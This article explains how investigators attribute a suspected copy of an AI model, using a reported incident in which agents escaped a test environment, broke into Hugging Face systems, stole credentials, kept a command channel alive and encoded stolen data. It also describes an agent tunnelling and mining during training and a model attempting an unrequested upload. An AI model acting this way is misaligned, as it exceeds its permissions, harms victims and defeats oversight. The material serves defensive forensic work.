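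Overlapping use of a key is better evidence. If requests using the same key come from the company's office from 10:00 to 10:05 and from a rented server in another country at 10:02, two programs probably have the key. One might be a script run by a colleague or a thief, so the investigator still has to find out whether an agent is behind each set of requests.

The operator can test whether anything else is using the agent's key by giving the original agent a new key and cancelling the old one, which also helps contain the problem. Any further attempt to use the old key then comes from something else that has it. The provider will refuse the request but may record the address it came from. The test works only if the operator has first updated every legitimate program that used the old key.

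Cloud platforms also issue credentials to machines, and these should rarely appear anywhere else. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a security practitioner's analysis of the July attack, notes that Amazon's GuardDuty monitoring service has alerts for credentials used away from the machine they were issued to. It also recommends looking for a server that requests credentials for services it doesn't run. The second check matters when an agent works from the compromised server itself, because the address then looks normal.

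An outside machine can also appear to be inside the company. According to OpenAI, agents used Hugging Face's VPN credentials to connect a machine hosted by another company to Hugging Face's private network. A search for unfamiliar outside addresses could miss a machine like this, so the investigator should also check the VPN's device list for new entries.

In the same attack, agents obtained a signing key, a secret that a service uses to prove that its login tokens are genuine. They could then make valid tokens themselves. According to trackr.live, the service that normally issues the tokens would have no record of these. The systems that accepted them might have a record. A valid token that the service didn't issue is strong evidence that someone else has the signing key, but it doesn't identify who made the token.

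### What the provider can see

An AI provider can record the IP address, time, model and size of every request made with an API key, while its customer may see only a daily total. If the total doubles, the customer knows that something changed, but the provider can tell whether the extra requests came from the usual address.

The provider can also search across accounts. If a copied agent switches to a key stolen from another customer, its new requests won't appear in the first customer's records, but the provider might still find it by searching for the same persona or memory text under the other account. This depends on how long the provider keeps the text of requests and whether its contracts allow staff to search it. Some customers pay for the text not to be kept at all.

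An operator should therefore ask the provider for something specific, such as every address that used the key between Friday afternoon and Monday morning.

The provider doesn't see everything either. It receives the results of the agent's commands only when the harness includes them in a later request. A script that the agent left running may never contact the provider.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the July attack

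Hugging Face had many records of what the agents did in July 2026, but at first it didn't know whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. On 27 July the company published a detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it made the timeline. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from another company's computing service, which the agents had used as a base. Its staff matched these logs to individual commands and to the answers the agents submitted to their hacking benchmark. They then compared the actions with Hugging Face's own logs from its dataset-processing machines, API,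 and pods (groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together).

Joining the logs made both sets more useful, because the base's logs recorded what the agents tried to do and Hugging Face's logs could show what reached its systems. The agents had administrator rights on the base and could have altered the logs there, so an action that also appears in Hugging Face's logs is much better established than one that appears only in the base's logs.

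The company recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters, meaning groups of actions rather than Kubernetes clusters. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack gives the exact total as 17,613, which matches the sum of the daily figures noze reports.

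| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face's systems and gaining wider access |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and using stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

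On the Saturday, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings, but trackr.live reports that they neither raised the alert's priority nor called in the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so their number doesn't measure the damage. Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, told the magazine that every destructive request the agent sent to the cloud platform used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. An investigator who counted delete commands and ignored this setting would badly overstate what happened. The total of 17,613 includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the real number may be higher.

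The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent, so a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, noze reports. The investigators found the rest after they worked out how to decode the data. A search of saved network traffic for an agent's prompt or notes can miss them for the same reason, so finding nothing may only mean that the text was encoded.

Some evidence comes from outside both companies. The agents left files in two public repositories, which a threat-monitoring service had been tracking. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the service listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510 of them. Their upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes, from Saturday evening to early Sunday, UTC. That is only about 8% of the whole period, but it includes the time when the agents were gaining wider access. The service recorded the upload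 times itself, so they can be used to check Hugging Face's timeline independently.

### The workloads that restarted themselves

The part of the attack that looks most like self-replication began on 11 July. According to noze, an agent had created a pod with administrator access to the machine beneath it by 19:53 UTC. The agent then used this access to set up workloads on eleven machines, called nodes, and these workloads restarted after someone stopped them. trackr.live also reports eleven nodes and says that deleting the pods alone would not have ended the activity. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes.

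Kubernetes can keep an audit log of who created each pod, and each pod's record includes the node it ran on. An investigator can use both to count the affected nodes and find the account that created a replacement pod. A pod that returns after deletion normally has the name of the Kubernetes controller that manages it in its record. If that name is missing, another program is probably recreating the pod, perhaps from the node itself. Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes doesn't keep the audit log unless the customer turns it on, according to trackr.live.

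The count of eleven nodes is less certain than it may appear. Both noze and trackr.live were summarising Hugging Face's timeline, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's later report says agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and gained administrator rights on "at least one production node". One node can run several workers, so the 41 workers could fit on eleven nodes, but OpenAI doesn't say they did and confirms only one node.

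The two companies also describe the agents' access differently. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as saying the agent gained full administrator rights over two Kubernetes clusters within one second. OpenAI reports that the agent gained access equivalent to an administrator's in one cluster and created a powerful pod in another. The companies may be defining administrator rights differently, because an agent that can create such a pod already has a great deal of control.

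None of these accounts describes model weights on Hugging Face's nodes. OpenAI reports that a script on the compromised workers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results. The models that chose the commands stayed on OpenAI's systems. The workloads were a form of persistence, but not copies of the models. Hugging Face's first statement described the agents' command channel as "self-migrating", which a reader could easily take to mean the AI was moving itself from machine to machine.

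The logs also couldn't show how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but METR and Redwood Research later found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another. Several agents sending commands through the same base can look like one in the victim's logs.

### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events from the attack. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

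Hugging Face first tried leading models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, through commercial APIs. The work required sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran a reduced-precision version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

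Hugging Face advised teams to have a model that can run in-house chosen and tested before an incident happens. It stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A team that follows this advice should record when and where it starts the model, because a colleague could mistake the new inference server for a replica of the agent.

### How the two investigations met

On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a hosted model whose safety measures had been bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. The logs contained the agents' commands, but different models can produce the same command. The traffic came through another company's machine and public websites, not from an address that obviously belonged to OpenAI. Comparing the agents' work with the output of public models would also have been of limited use,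 because OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems that at first seemed unrelated to the attack.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an online storage account the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible.

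The matching credentials alone left some doubt, since two attackers can steal the same password. But Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's account as the victim's view and says OpenAI supplied what Hugging Face couldn't. Hugging Face's logs contained the server's name, but only OpenAI could connect it to a particular test and the models taking it.

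## Who or what started the copying?

Suppose an engineer has established that a second copy of the model exists and that a command from the agent's harness wrote it. The command could have originated from a colleague's message, a line in a memory file, a web page the agent read or the agent's own plan. Each of these can end in the same `cp` process with the same parent. Gruber and Hilgert treat attribution as the last stage of an investigation because it recovers no new evidence. Investigators have to interpret how the existing evidence fits together, so two careful people can disagree about the cause even if they agree on every log entry.

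### Working backwards from the command

The investigator starts at the tool call that made the copy and works backward through the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert suggest checking what the reasoning before the call referred to, such as a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled trigger or the agent's own earlier reasoning. The investigator then has to find out where that item came from.

If no tool call in any session matches the copy, the model may not have been involved. A script, another program or a person using the agent's account could have made the copy.

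Copying often results from a chain of events. Suppose a user tells the agent in March to remember that backups should include everything, and the agent writes this in its memory file. In November another user asks for a backup, and the agent copies the model along with the documents. A report that listed only the November request would omit the March instruction that led the agent to include the model, and the next backup would include the model again.

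Memory files need extra care because they change. OpenClaw puts the main memory file into the agent's prompt and tells the agent to read its two most recent daily notes when a session starts. An investigator can often reconstruct earlier versions from the transcript, except for changes made outside the agent's tools. If Thursday's transcript shows twelve lines in the memory file and Monday's file has thirteen, with no edit by the agent in between, something else added a line, and an audit record of the write may identify what it was.

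OpenClaw's session index sometimes lists the workspace files in the prompt and how many characters came from each. If the index records 1,840 characters for a file that now has 1,930, the file has probably changed since the session. However, the list may describe only the most recent state.

### Causes that are easy to confuse

| Possible causes | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|
| A user's request, or text planted by an outsider | Whether the instruction arrived as a message from a known sender or in something the agent opened, such as a page or email |
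| A user's request, or a standing instruction in the system prompt or memory | Whether any message in the session mentions copying, and what dated backups of the settings and memory files contain |
| A memory note by the agent, or one by somebody else | A tool call that wrote the line, or the audit record of the write |
| Planted text, or the agent's own plan | Whether the agent read the text before its reasoning first mentioned copying, and whether both give the same destination |
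| A scheduled prompt to the agent, or a scheduled script | Whether the model received a request at that time |
| A script the agent wrote, or one that predates the agent | Older backups and the script's version history |
| The agent, or a person using its account | Whether the process descends from the harness or from a login |
| The agent's own plan, or a broad reading of a request | Whether a copy would help to do what the user asked for |

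In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions for the model where an agent is likely to read them. *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's paper about an agent model called ROME, lists three places where the team planted such instructions to create safety training tasks: the prompt, the files and dependencies of a code repository, and the tools, such as in their descriptions. An investigator who checked only web pages and emails could miss an instruction planted in a tool's description.

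Planted text can explain the copy only if the model read it before deciding to make one. If a plan to copy appears in the agent's reasoning at 14:02 and the agent opened the hostile page at 14:10, the page can't have prompted the plan. If the agent opened the page first and then sent the files to an address on it, the page is the likely cause. The outsider may have changed the page since then, so the transcript could hold the only surviving version.

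People can also give instructions through somebody else's chat account. For Telegram messages, OpenClaw stores the sender's display name, handle and numeric ID. Anyone can change their display name, so the investigator should check the numeric ID instead. The ID identifies only the account, and someone other than its owner may have been using it.

OpenClaw can hold a risky command until a person approves it. An approval shows that somebody had the chance to stop the copy, but not that they suggested it or understood what the command would include.

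### A firewall alert that led back to the agent

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the servers where the ROME team was training its model. They included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, either a badly configured network control or a break-in from outside.

The violations recurred over several training runs with no clear pattern in their timing, which made a scheduled job less likely. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs for those episodes contained the tool calls that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, the agent had opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have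 let someone bypass the firewall's limits on incoming connections. The agent had also used the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

The tool calls are better evidence than the matching times. Agents on a training server may run code for most of the day, so an alert with an unrelated cause will often coincide with an episode. If agents ran code 90% of the time, there would be about a one-in-three chance that ten unrelated alerts would all coincide with episodes. A tool call that opened the exact connection in the alert removes most of this doubt.

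According to *Let It Flow*, the task prompts didn't request tunnels or mining, and the tasks didn't require them. The paper calls the agent's tunnelling and mining "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It doesn't report that the agent copied its weights.

This rules out a direct request but leaves other causes open. The paper's account of the incident doesn't mention a search for planted text in the material the agent had read, and it doesn't quote the agent's reasoning. The team had built some training tasks from terminal sessions on developer forums, so the model might have picked up some of these commands as habits. The evidence that the agent started the traffic is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why it did so.

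### The four classes of autonomy

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into four classes: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, and indeterminate. An investigator should classify each action separately, because one session can contain actions from several classes. In each of these invented cases, a copy of the model ends up on store-2.

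If an engineer writes "Copy /models to store-2 before Thursday's migration" and the agent does it, the engineer directly instructed the copy, even if they later forget the message. If the agent also started an inference server on store-2, investigators would need to classify that action separately.

In the Monday morning example, the user asked the agent on Friday to make sure nothing got lost over the weekend. Copying the model is one way to do that, although most users would probably expect a copy of their documents. The copying is therefore classified as an action the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction. That would be true even if the result horrified the user, because the class describes how the action relates to the request, not whether it was sensible.

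Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the spelling in a manual. While looking for the file, the agent opens a calendar entry that says the server will be wiped on Sunday. It copies the model to store-2 and then goes back to the spelling. The agent initiated the copy, because nothing in the request, the system prompt or the memory files called for one, and the calendar entry only said what would happen to the server. If the entry had told agents to move their files to store-2, the agent would have been following somebody's instruction.

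At 03:12, a command run under the agent's account copied the model. This case is indeterminate because the server had no audit rules, the session's transcript is missing, and two engineers know the account's password. The report should name the records that could still settle it, such as the provider's list of requests from around 03:12.

These classes don't clearly cover an agent that obeys text planted by an outsider, because "directly instructed" refers to the user. Calling the copy "initiated by the agent" would hide the outsider's part. Naming the source is clearer, for example "instructed by text on a web page". If an old script made the copy, or a person made it while logged in as the agent, none of the classes applies because the agent didn't act.

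### Running a command and choosing to copy

A tool call, the process lineage and the file on store-2 can establish that the agent ran the command. Saying that the agent "chose to copy itself" also implies that the model knew the command would copy its own weights and ran it for that purpose, and process records can't show either.

An agent may copy its own weights without knowing it, for example when a user asks it to archive a 900 GB folder that contains the model's 54 GB file. To find out whether the agent knew, the investigator can check whether it had opened the settings that give the model's location, listed the folder's contents or mentioned the weights in its reasoning. A command that names only the model file, rather than the whole folder, also suggests that the agent selected the file deliberately.

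The agent's next actions can help show what the copy was for. If it told the user about the copy and went back to work, a backup is a good explanation. That explanation is weaker if the agent started an inference server with the copied weights, tested it and left all this out of its report to the user.

The agent's motive is harder to establish. Gruber and Hilgert describe reasoning traces as the closest available approximation to an agent's intent, but these traces often omit information that shaped the model's decisions. An investigator can report the agent's stated reason, what other information it had at the time and whether its actions fit that reason. Timing sometimes rules out a motive. For example, a shutdown notice that reached the agent at 15:00 can't explain a copy that began at 14:00.

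If an investigator reports that the agent described the copy as a backup in its reasoning, other people can check that finding. Saying that the agent wanted to survive goes well beyond it. If the agent copies itself much more often after reading a shutdown notice, the investigator can say that the notice made copying more likely, without claiming to know what the agent wanted.

### Rerunning the episode

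A single rerun can show that an agent is capable of making the copy, but it takes many to measure how often this happens and what it depends on. The investigator restores an isolated clone of the machine to its state before the session, sends the same request and records the result. After doing this perhaps 20 times, the investigator changes one part of the situation and repeats the set. The results for Friday's session might look like this:

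| Version of the session | Runs in which the agent tried to copy the model |
|---|---|
| As it was on Friday | 8 of 20 |
| With an empty memory file | 7 of 20 |
| With the request replaced by "Tidy up the workspace" | 0 of 20 |

These results would support the explanation that the user's request led to the copy. If the wording made no difference, all eight attempts would fall in the original group by chance only about once in 600 times. The difference between eight and seven is too small to mean anything. Friday's request made a copy more likely but not inevitable, since the agent didn't try to copy the model in 25 of the 40 runs that used it.

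An agent that didn't make the copy in any of 20 runs may still make it sometimes. If it makes the copy in 14% of runs on average, there is about a 5% chance that it would make none in 20.

Gruber and Hilgert give three reasons why identical requests can lead to different actions. The model generates text partly at random, so its reasoning and choice of tool may differ. The harness builds the prompt from memory and workspace files that may have changed slightly between runs. Outside services may respond differently, for example because a website has new content.

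An investigator can reduce the last two kinds of variation by restoring the old files, setting the clone's clock to Friday and replaying saved responses from outside services. The model's randomness should stay at the setting it had during the incident. With randomness turned off, the model might give the same answer 20 times, and that answer might not be the one it gave on Friday.

The reruns should use the same model, which may be impossible if the provider has updated or withdrawn it. The clone has no outside connection, so the investigator should count attempts to copy the model rather than completed transfers.

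Resuming a long session from a saved point can be quicker than starting again, but the choice of point can decide the result. If the saved text already includes the agent's sentence "I should copy the model too", nearly every run may go on to make the copy. Even if 19 out of 20 runs did so, investigators couldn't tell from that where the idea came from, so the rerun has to begin before the idea first appears.

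A leading prompt causes the same problem. The prompt "Show how you would preserve yourself before a shutdown" gives the agent a threat and a goal. An agent that responds by copying its weights is doing what the prompt asked. The investigator should compare the test prompt with the original and be able to justify every addition. A leading prompt can still help show what an agent is able to do or where it would send the files, but not how often it would copy itself without being asked.

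### Cohere's report on Qwen

A dispute in October 2026 over a report from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, centred on leading prompts. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model listed details of the machine it was running on and then tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

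The file held only a short test string, so the model wasn't trying to copy itself. But Cohere had to explain an action that nobody had requested, which is the same problem someone investigating a copy faces.

The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model hadn't tried to send anything. The contradiction doesn't prove that the model was trying to deceive, since a model can also fail to follow its stated plan. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that a researcher who reviewed the evidence found no sign of deliberate concealment.

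CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests. Cohere estimates that a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week might produce up to 100 attempts a week. This estimate assumes that the service's work resembles the tests.

A rate this low makes reruns difficult. If each action has the same probability p of being an upload attempt, the chance of seeing at least one in n actions is:

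1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100,000, a hundred reruns of 50 actions each would have only about a 5% chance of producing an attempt. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 6,000 reruns. But Cohere's figure is an average over many tasks, and the rate for this particular request could be much higher. Investigators can find out by repeating the original request unchanged.

To investigate the cause, Cohere gave Qwen the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. The Indian Express reported that Qwen filled in web addresses, including some for Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted.

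The critics have a good point about frequency, because giving the model the start of a network command already commits it to a network request, leaving only the details open. The test can still show which addresses the model tends to produce, and giving other models the same opening for comparison would make it more informative. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt happened without the model being given the start of a command. If that is right, the objection weakens the follow-up test but doesn't explain the original attempt.

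Cohere said the behaviour could be a harmless remnant of the environments in which Alibaba trained the model or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and that nobody outside the lab could tell which. Outside researchers favoured the training explanation. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if these routinely saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default.

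By Cohere's account, the model started the upload, because the request didn't call for one. That doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, since under either one the model would have started the upload without a user's request. Records from the test machine can't show which explanation is right either. Alibaba's training tasks might, if they contain uploads of similar test files to the same server.

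After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces from its tests and a script to reproduce the behaviour. One previously sceptical researcher concluded there was strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. The invented addresses fit the training explanation somewhat better, because a mechanism for collecting data would need to send it to an address that somebody controls. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation" and that Cohere had seen odd behaviour in its own models too.

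Cohere has a commercial interest in the case. It sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI" and competes with open-weight models such as Qwen. In its report, Cohere also urged governments to clarify whether restrictions on Chinese AI cover models installed on government computers. Alibaba had not commented when the first news stories appeared. Other people can check Cohere's interpretation against the published traces, but Cohere decided what to release. The script allows a more independent check, because another laboratory can run it on its own machines and count the attempts, as long as it counts unprompted runs separately from those that begin with part of a network command.

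## How should rival explanations be weighed and reported?

Forensic scientists compare how probable each finding would be under each rival explanation. Checking only whether the evidence fits an agent copying itself is not enough, because it often will. For example, a second weights file with a matching hash fits that explanation, but it fits a backup just as well.

### The likelihood ratio

The comparison for a single finding is called its likelihood ratio:

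LR = P(finding | the agent made the copy) / P(finding | an ordinary process made the copy)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "if". A ratio above 1 supports the agent explanation, a ratio below 1 supports the ordinary process, and a ratio of 1 supports neither. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommended this approach for every kind of forensic evidence in its 2015 guideline.

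The second 54 GB file that the engineer found in `/archive` has the same hash as the company's model. Any faithful copy would, whoever made it, so the match has a likelihood ratio near 1 on the question of who made this one. People overrate the match because it is overwhelming evidence that the file is the company's model, which is a different question. ENFSI warns of the same mistake with DNA. When nobody disputes whose DNA it is, a huge ratio for its source can be mistaken for strong support for one account of how it got there.

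Process lineage is more useful. Suppose the records would trace the copy to the agent's shell 80% of the time if the agent made it, and 0.4% of the time if an ordinary process did. The second case could happen if an engineer ran the backup from the agent's terminal, or if a reused process ID pointed to the wrong parent. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.004, or 200.

Suppose instead that the backup history lists the file and the backup job is older than the agent's session. The engineer might expect to find this 1% of the time if the agent made the copy and 50% of the time if an ordinary process did, since backups account for only some ordinary copies, which gives a ratio of 1 to 50. All these figures are invented, as are those in the calculations below unless a source is named.

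### From ratios to odds

To reach a conclusion, the investigator also needs the prior odds, which are the odds before considering these findings:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

*Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) describes the likelihood ratio as a factor that updates earlier beliefs. If ordinary processes make 50 unexplained copies for every one that an agent makes, the prior odds that an agent made a given unexplained copy are 1 to 50.

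| Findings | Calculation | Odds that the agent made the copy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/50 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Matching hash | 1/50 × 1 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Matching hash and lineage from the agent's shell | 1/50 × 1 × 200 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Matching hash and an older backup job | 1/50 × 1 × 1/50 | 1 to 2,500 | 0.04% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 5,100 unexplained copies, of which agents made 100 and ordinary processes made 5,000. The lineage would lead to the agent's shell for 80 of the copies made by agents and 20 of those made by ordinary processes. Agents would therefore have made 80 of the 100 copies with that lineage.

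A common error, called the transposed conditional or the prosecutor's fallacy, is to reason that because an ordinary process would leave this lineage only 0.4% of the time, the agent is 99.6% likely to have made the copy. Investigators who reason this way confuse the probability of the finding given an ordinary process with the probability of an ordinary process given the finding, and they ignore how rare copying by agents was to begin with.

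The 80% also assumes that one of the two explanations is true, but ENFSI points out that both can be false. If the engineer found the lineage and the backup entry together, that would strongly suggest a missing explanation. For example, the agent may have started the existing backup job itself. Multiplying would give odds of 2 to 25, or about 7%, without accounting for such an explanation.

### How much the prior matters

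People who agree on every ratio can still reach different conclusions because they start from different odds.

| Prior odds | After finding lineage from the agent's shell | After finding an older backup job instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 1 to 25 (4%) | 1 to 250,000 |
| 1 to 500 | 2 to 5 (29%) | 1 to 25,000 |
| 1 to 50 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 2,500 |
| 1 to 5 | 40 to 1 (98%) | 1 to 250 |
| 1 to 1 | 200 to 1 (99.5%) | 1 to 50 |

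The best source for the prior is the operator's history of similar alarms. The prior also depends on the agent's access to the weights. Success rates from experiments are a poor guide because they mostly measure what agents can do when asked, rather than how often they do it unprompted.

In a criminal case, the expert normally reports the ratio and leaves the prior to the court. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, recommends stating that strong support for one explanation doesn't by itself make it the more likely one. A company investigating its own agent has no court to supply the prior, so someone there has to choose one. The report should state the prior separately from the ratios so that readers who disagree with it can substitute their own.

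### Setting expectations before looking

Once investigators know what the logs contain, almost any result can seem like what they expected. ENFSI advises them to write down the possible findings and their approximate probabilities before starting the examination. If an investigator already knows the results, a colleague who doesn't can estimate the probabilities.

Investigators also shouldn't switch to a different question when the result isn't what they expected. In an example from the guideline, a suspect allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window. The examiner expected to find many glass fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes, but found only two, both matching one pane. Reporting only that the two fragments matched would be misleading, because the small number counts against the allegation. Similarly, an engineer who expected a 54 GB transfer and found 2 GB shouldn't report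 only that data left the machine.

An alarm usually begins with a finding, so the engineer can't predict everything in advance, but most of the records are still unopened at that point. In the teaching slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey (2025) recommends using the first observations to list and rank the explanations, predicting what traces each would leave, and then searching for them.

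A matrix is a convenient place to record the predictions. This one covers a suspected copy of the weights.

| Finding | Agent copied it | Backup or synchronisation | Training job | Person copied it by hand | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matches the original | Expected | Expected | Unlikely | Expected | Only against a training checkpoint |
| Agent says that it backed itself up | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weakly |
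| Modified time is earlier than created time | Possible | Expected | Unlikely | Possible | Weakly |
| Lineage leads to the agent's harness | Expected | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Yes |
| Lineage leads to the scheduler | Possible | Expected | Possible | Unlikely | Only once it is clear who added the job |
| Older backup job lists the file | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| Unrelated files arrived just before and after | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely | Possible | Yes |
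| Complete transcripts contain no matching tool call | Unlikely | Expected | Expected | Expected | Yes, against the agent |
| An inference server has loaded the copy | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Only against a backup |

Reading across a row shows whether that finding is worth collecting. The agent's statement often causes the alarm, but it does little to distinguish between the rival explanations in the columns. The backup history takes minutes to check and could show which explanation is right.

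### Records that share a source

An investigator can multiply the ratios for two findings only if the findings are independent under each explanation, meaning that if the explanation is true, knowing one finding doesn't change the probability of the other.

OpenClaw's transcript and runtime log fail this test because the same program writes both. Suppose both contain a copying command, and each would have a ratio of 20 on its own. Multiplying the ratios gives 400 and, with prior odds of 1 to 50, a probability of 89%.

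But a command that is in the transcript will nearly always be in the log as well, whether or not it produced the file. The right calculation uses the log's ratio given what the transcript already contains:

LR(transcript and log) = LR(transcript) × LR(log | transcript)

If the log would contain the command 98% of the time under the agent explanation and 95% of the time under the ordinary one, finding the command there multiplies the ratio by only 1.03. The combined ratio is then about 21, and the probability is 29%.

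Dependence can be harder to see when one program reads another's records. *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) describes a fault in older Unix systems. If the list of current users still included someone who had logged out, the program for switching accounts could copy that person's name into its own log. Both records then named the wrong person, so their agreement was not evidence that the name was right.

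When many findings depend on one another, investigators can use a Bayesian network, a diagram that links explanations and findings, with a probability for each link. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) explains that software can update every probability as the user enters each finding. For a single alarm, it is usually enough to group the records by the program that wrote them and count each group once.

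### When finding nothing counts

Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, define negative evidence as the failure to find a trace after looking for it. They argue that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can mislead. Finding nothing is evidence that an event didn't happen if the record would have captured the event and is still intact.

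If c is the chance that the record would show the copy had there been one, and false entries are rare, the ratio for finding nothing is about:

1 − c

If a record had a 90% chance of showing the copy, finding nothing in it gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which divides the odds of a copy by ten. At a 30% chance, the ratio is 0.7, which barely changes the odds. METR's first set of July transcripts had roughly 30% coverage and its last set roughly 90%, so finding nothing in the last set would have been much stronger evidence against a copy.

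A Swiss court overlooked this kind of evidence in a case discussed in *Digital evidence, 'absence' of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning* (Biedermann and Vuille, 2016). The police had found no signal from a suspect's mobile devices at the scene of an attack. The court said that this didn't necessarily exclude the suspect's presence, which was true but incomplete. Using example figures, Biedermann and Vuille calculate that the missing signal was about ten times more probable if the suspect was elsewhere than if the suspect was at the scene. They add that the ratio would move towards 1 if the attacker was likely to have switched the devices off. Negative evidence about an agent is weaker for the same reason if the agent knew how to avoid or erase a log.

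The investigator has to check that logging was working at the time. In the university network data in Casey's 2002 paper, the collector lost no flow records during a 15-minute period at 5 a.m. During another at 6:30 p.m., it captured 206,760 and lost 179,520, or 46%, because the network was busier and another device was accidentally limiting the traffic. Failing to find a brief connection in the evening records would be almost no evidence that it hadn't happened, although the same result from the morning records would be convincing.

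When a record is missing, Casey's slides give three explanations to compare: the evidence never existed, it disappeared by accident, or somebody removed it. If OpenClaw routinely deletes logs after 24 hours, the absence of last week's log has a ratio near 1. A ten-minute gap around the time of the copy, in an otherwise complete log, is more suspicious, but the engineer should still check whether the machine restarted.

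### How far to trust the record

Casey also proposed a scale for the certainty of digital evidence. The examples in the last column apply it to a suspected copy.

| Level | Casey's description in 2002 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The evidence contradicts known facts | A log dates the copy to before the disk existed |
| C1 | The evidence is highly questionable | A transcript with signs of tampering |
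| C2 | There is one source, with no protection against tampering | A transcript in a folder that the agent can edit |
| C3 | Tampering is harder, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion or there are unexplained inconsistencies | An audit record whose time doesn't match the file's |
| C4 | The evidence has protection against tampering, or several independent sources without it agree | A log entry already sent to a separate server |
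| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | Separately stored audit and flow records whose clocks differ by two seconds |
| C6 | The evidence is tamper-proof and unquestionable | None; Casey knew of no such source |

The 2002 scale applies to the data, not to conclusions drawn from it. A record that `cp` started at 02:14:06 can be rated C5 (almost certain) without making it almost certain that the agent intended to copy itself. In the version in Casey's 2025 slides, investigators rate the evidence in light of each explanation, so the same log might be C4 for the explanation that a backup job made the copy and C1 for the explanation that the agent did. A report that uses these levels should state which version it follows.

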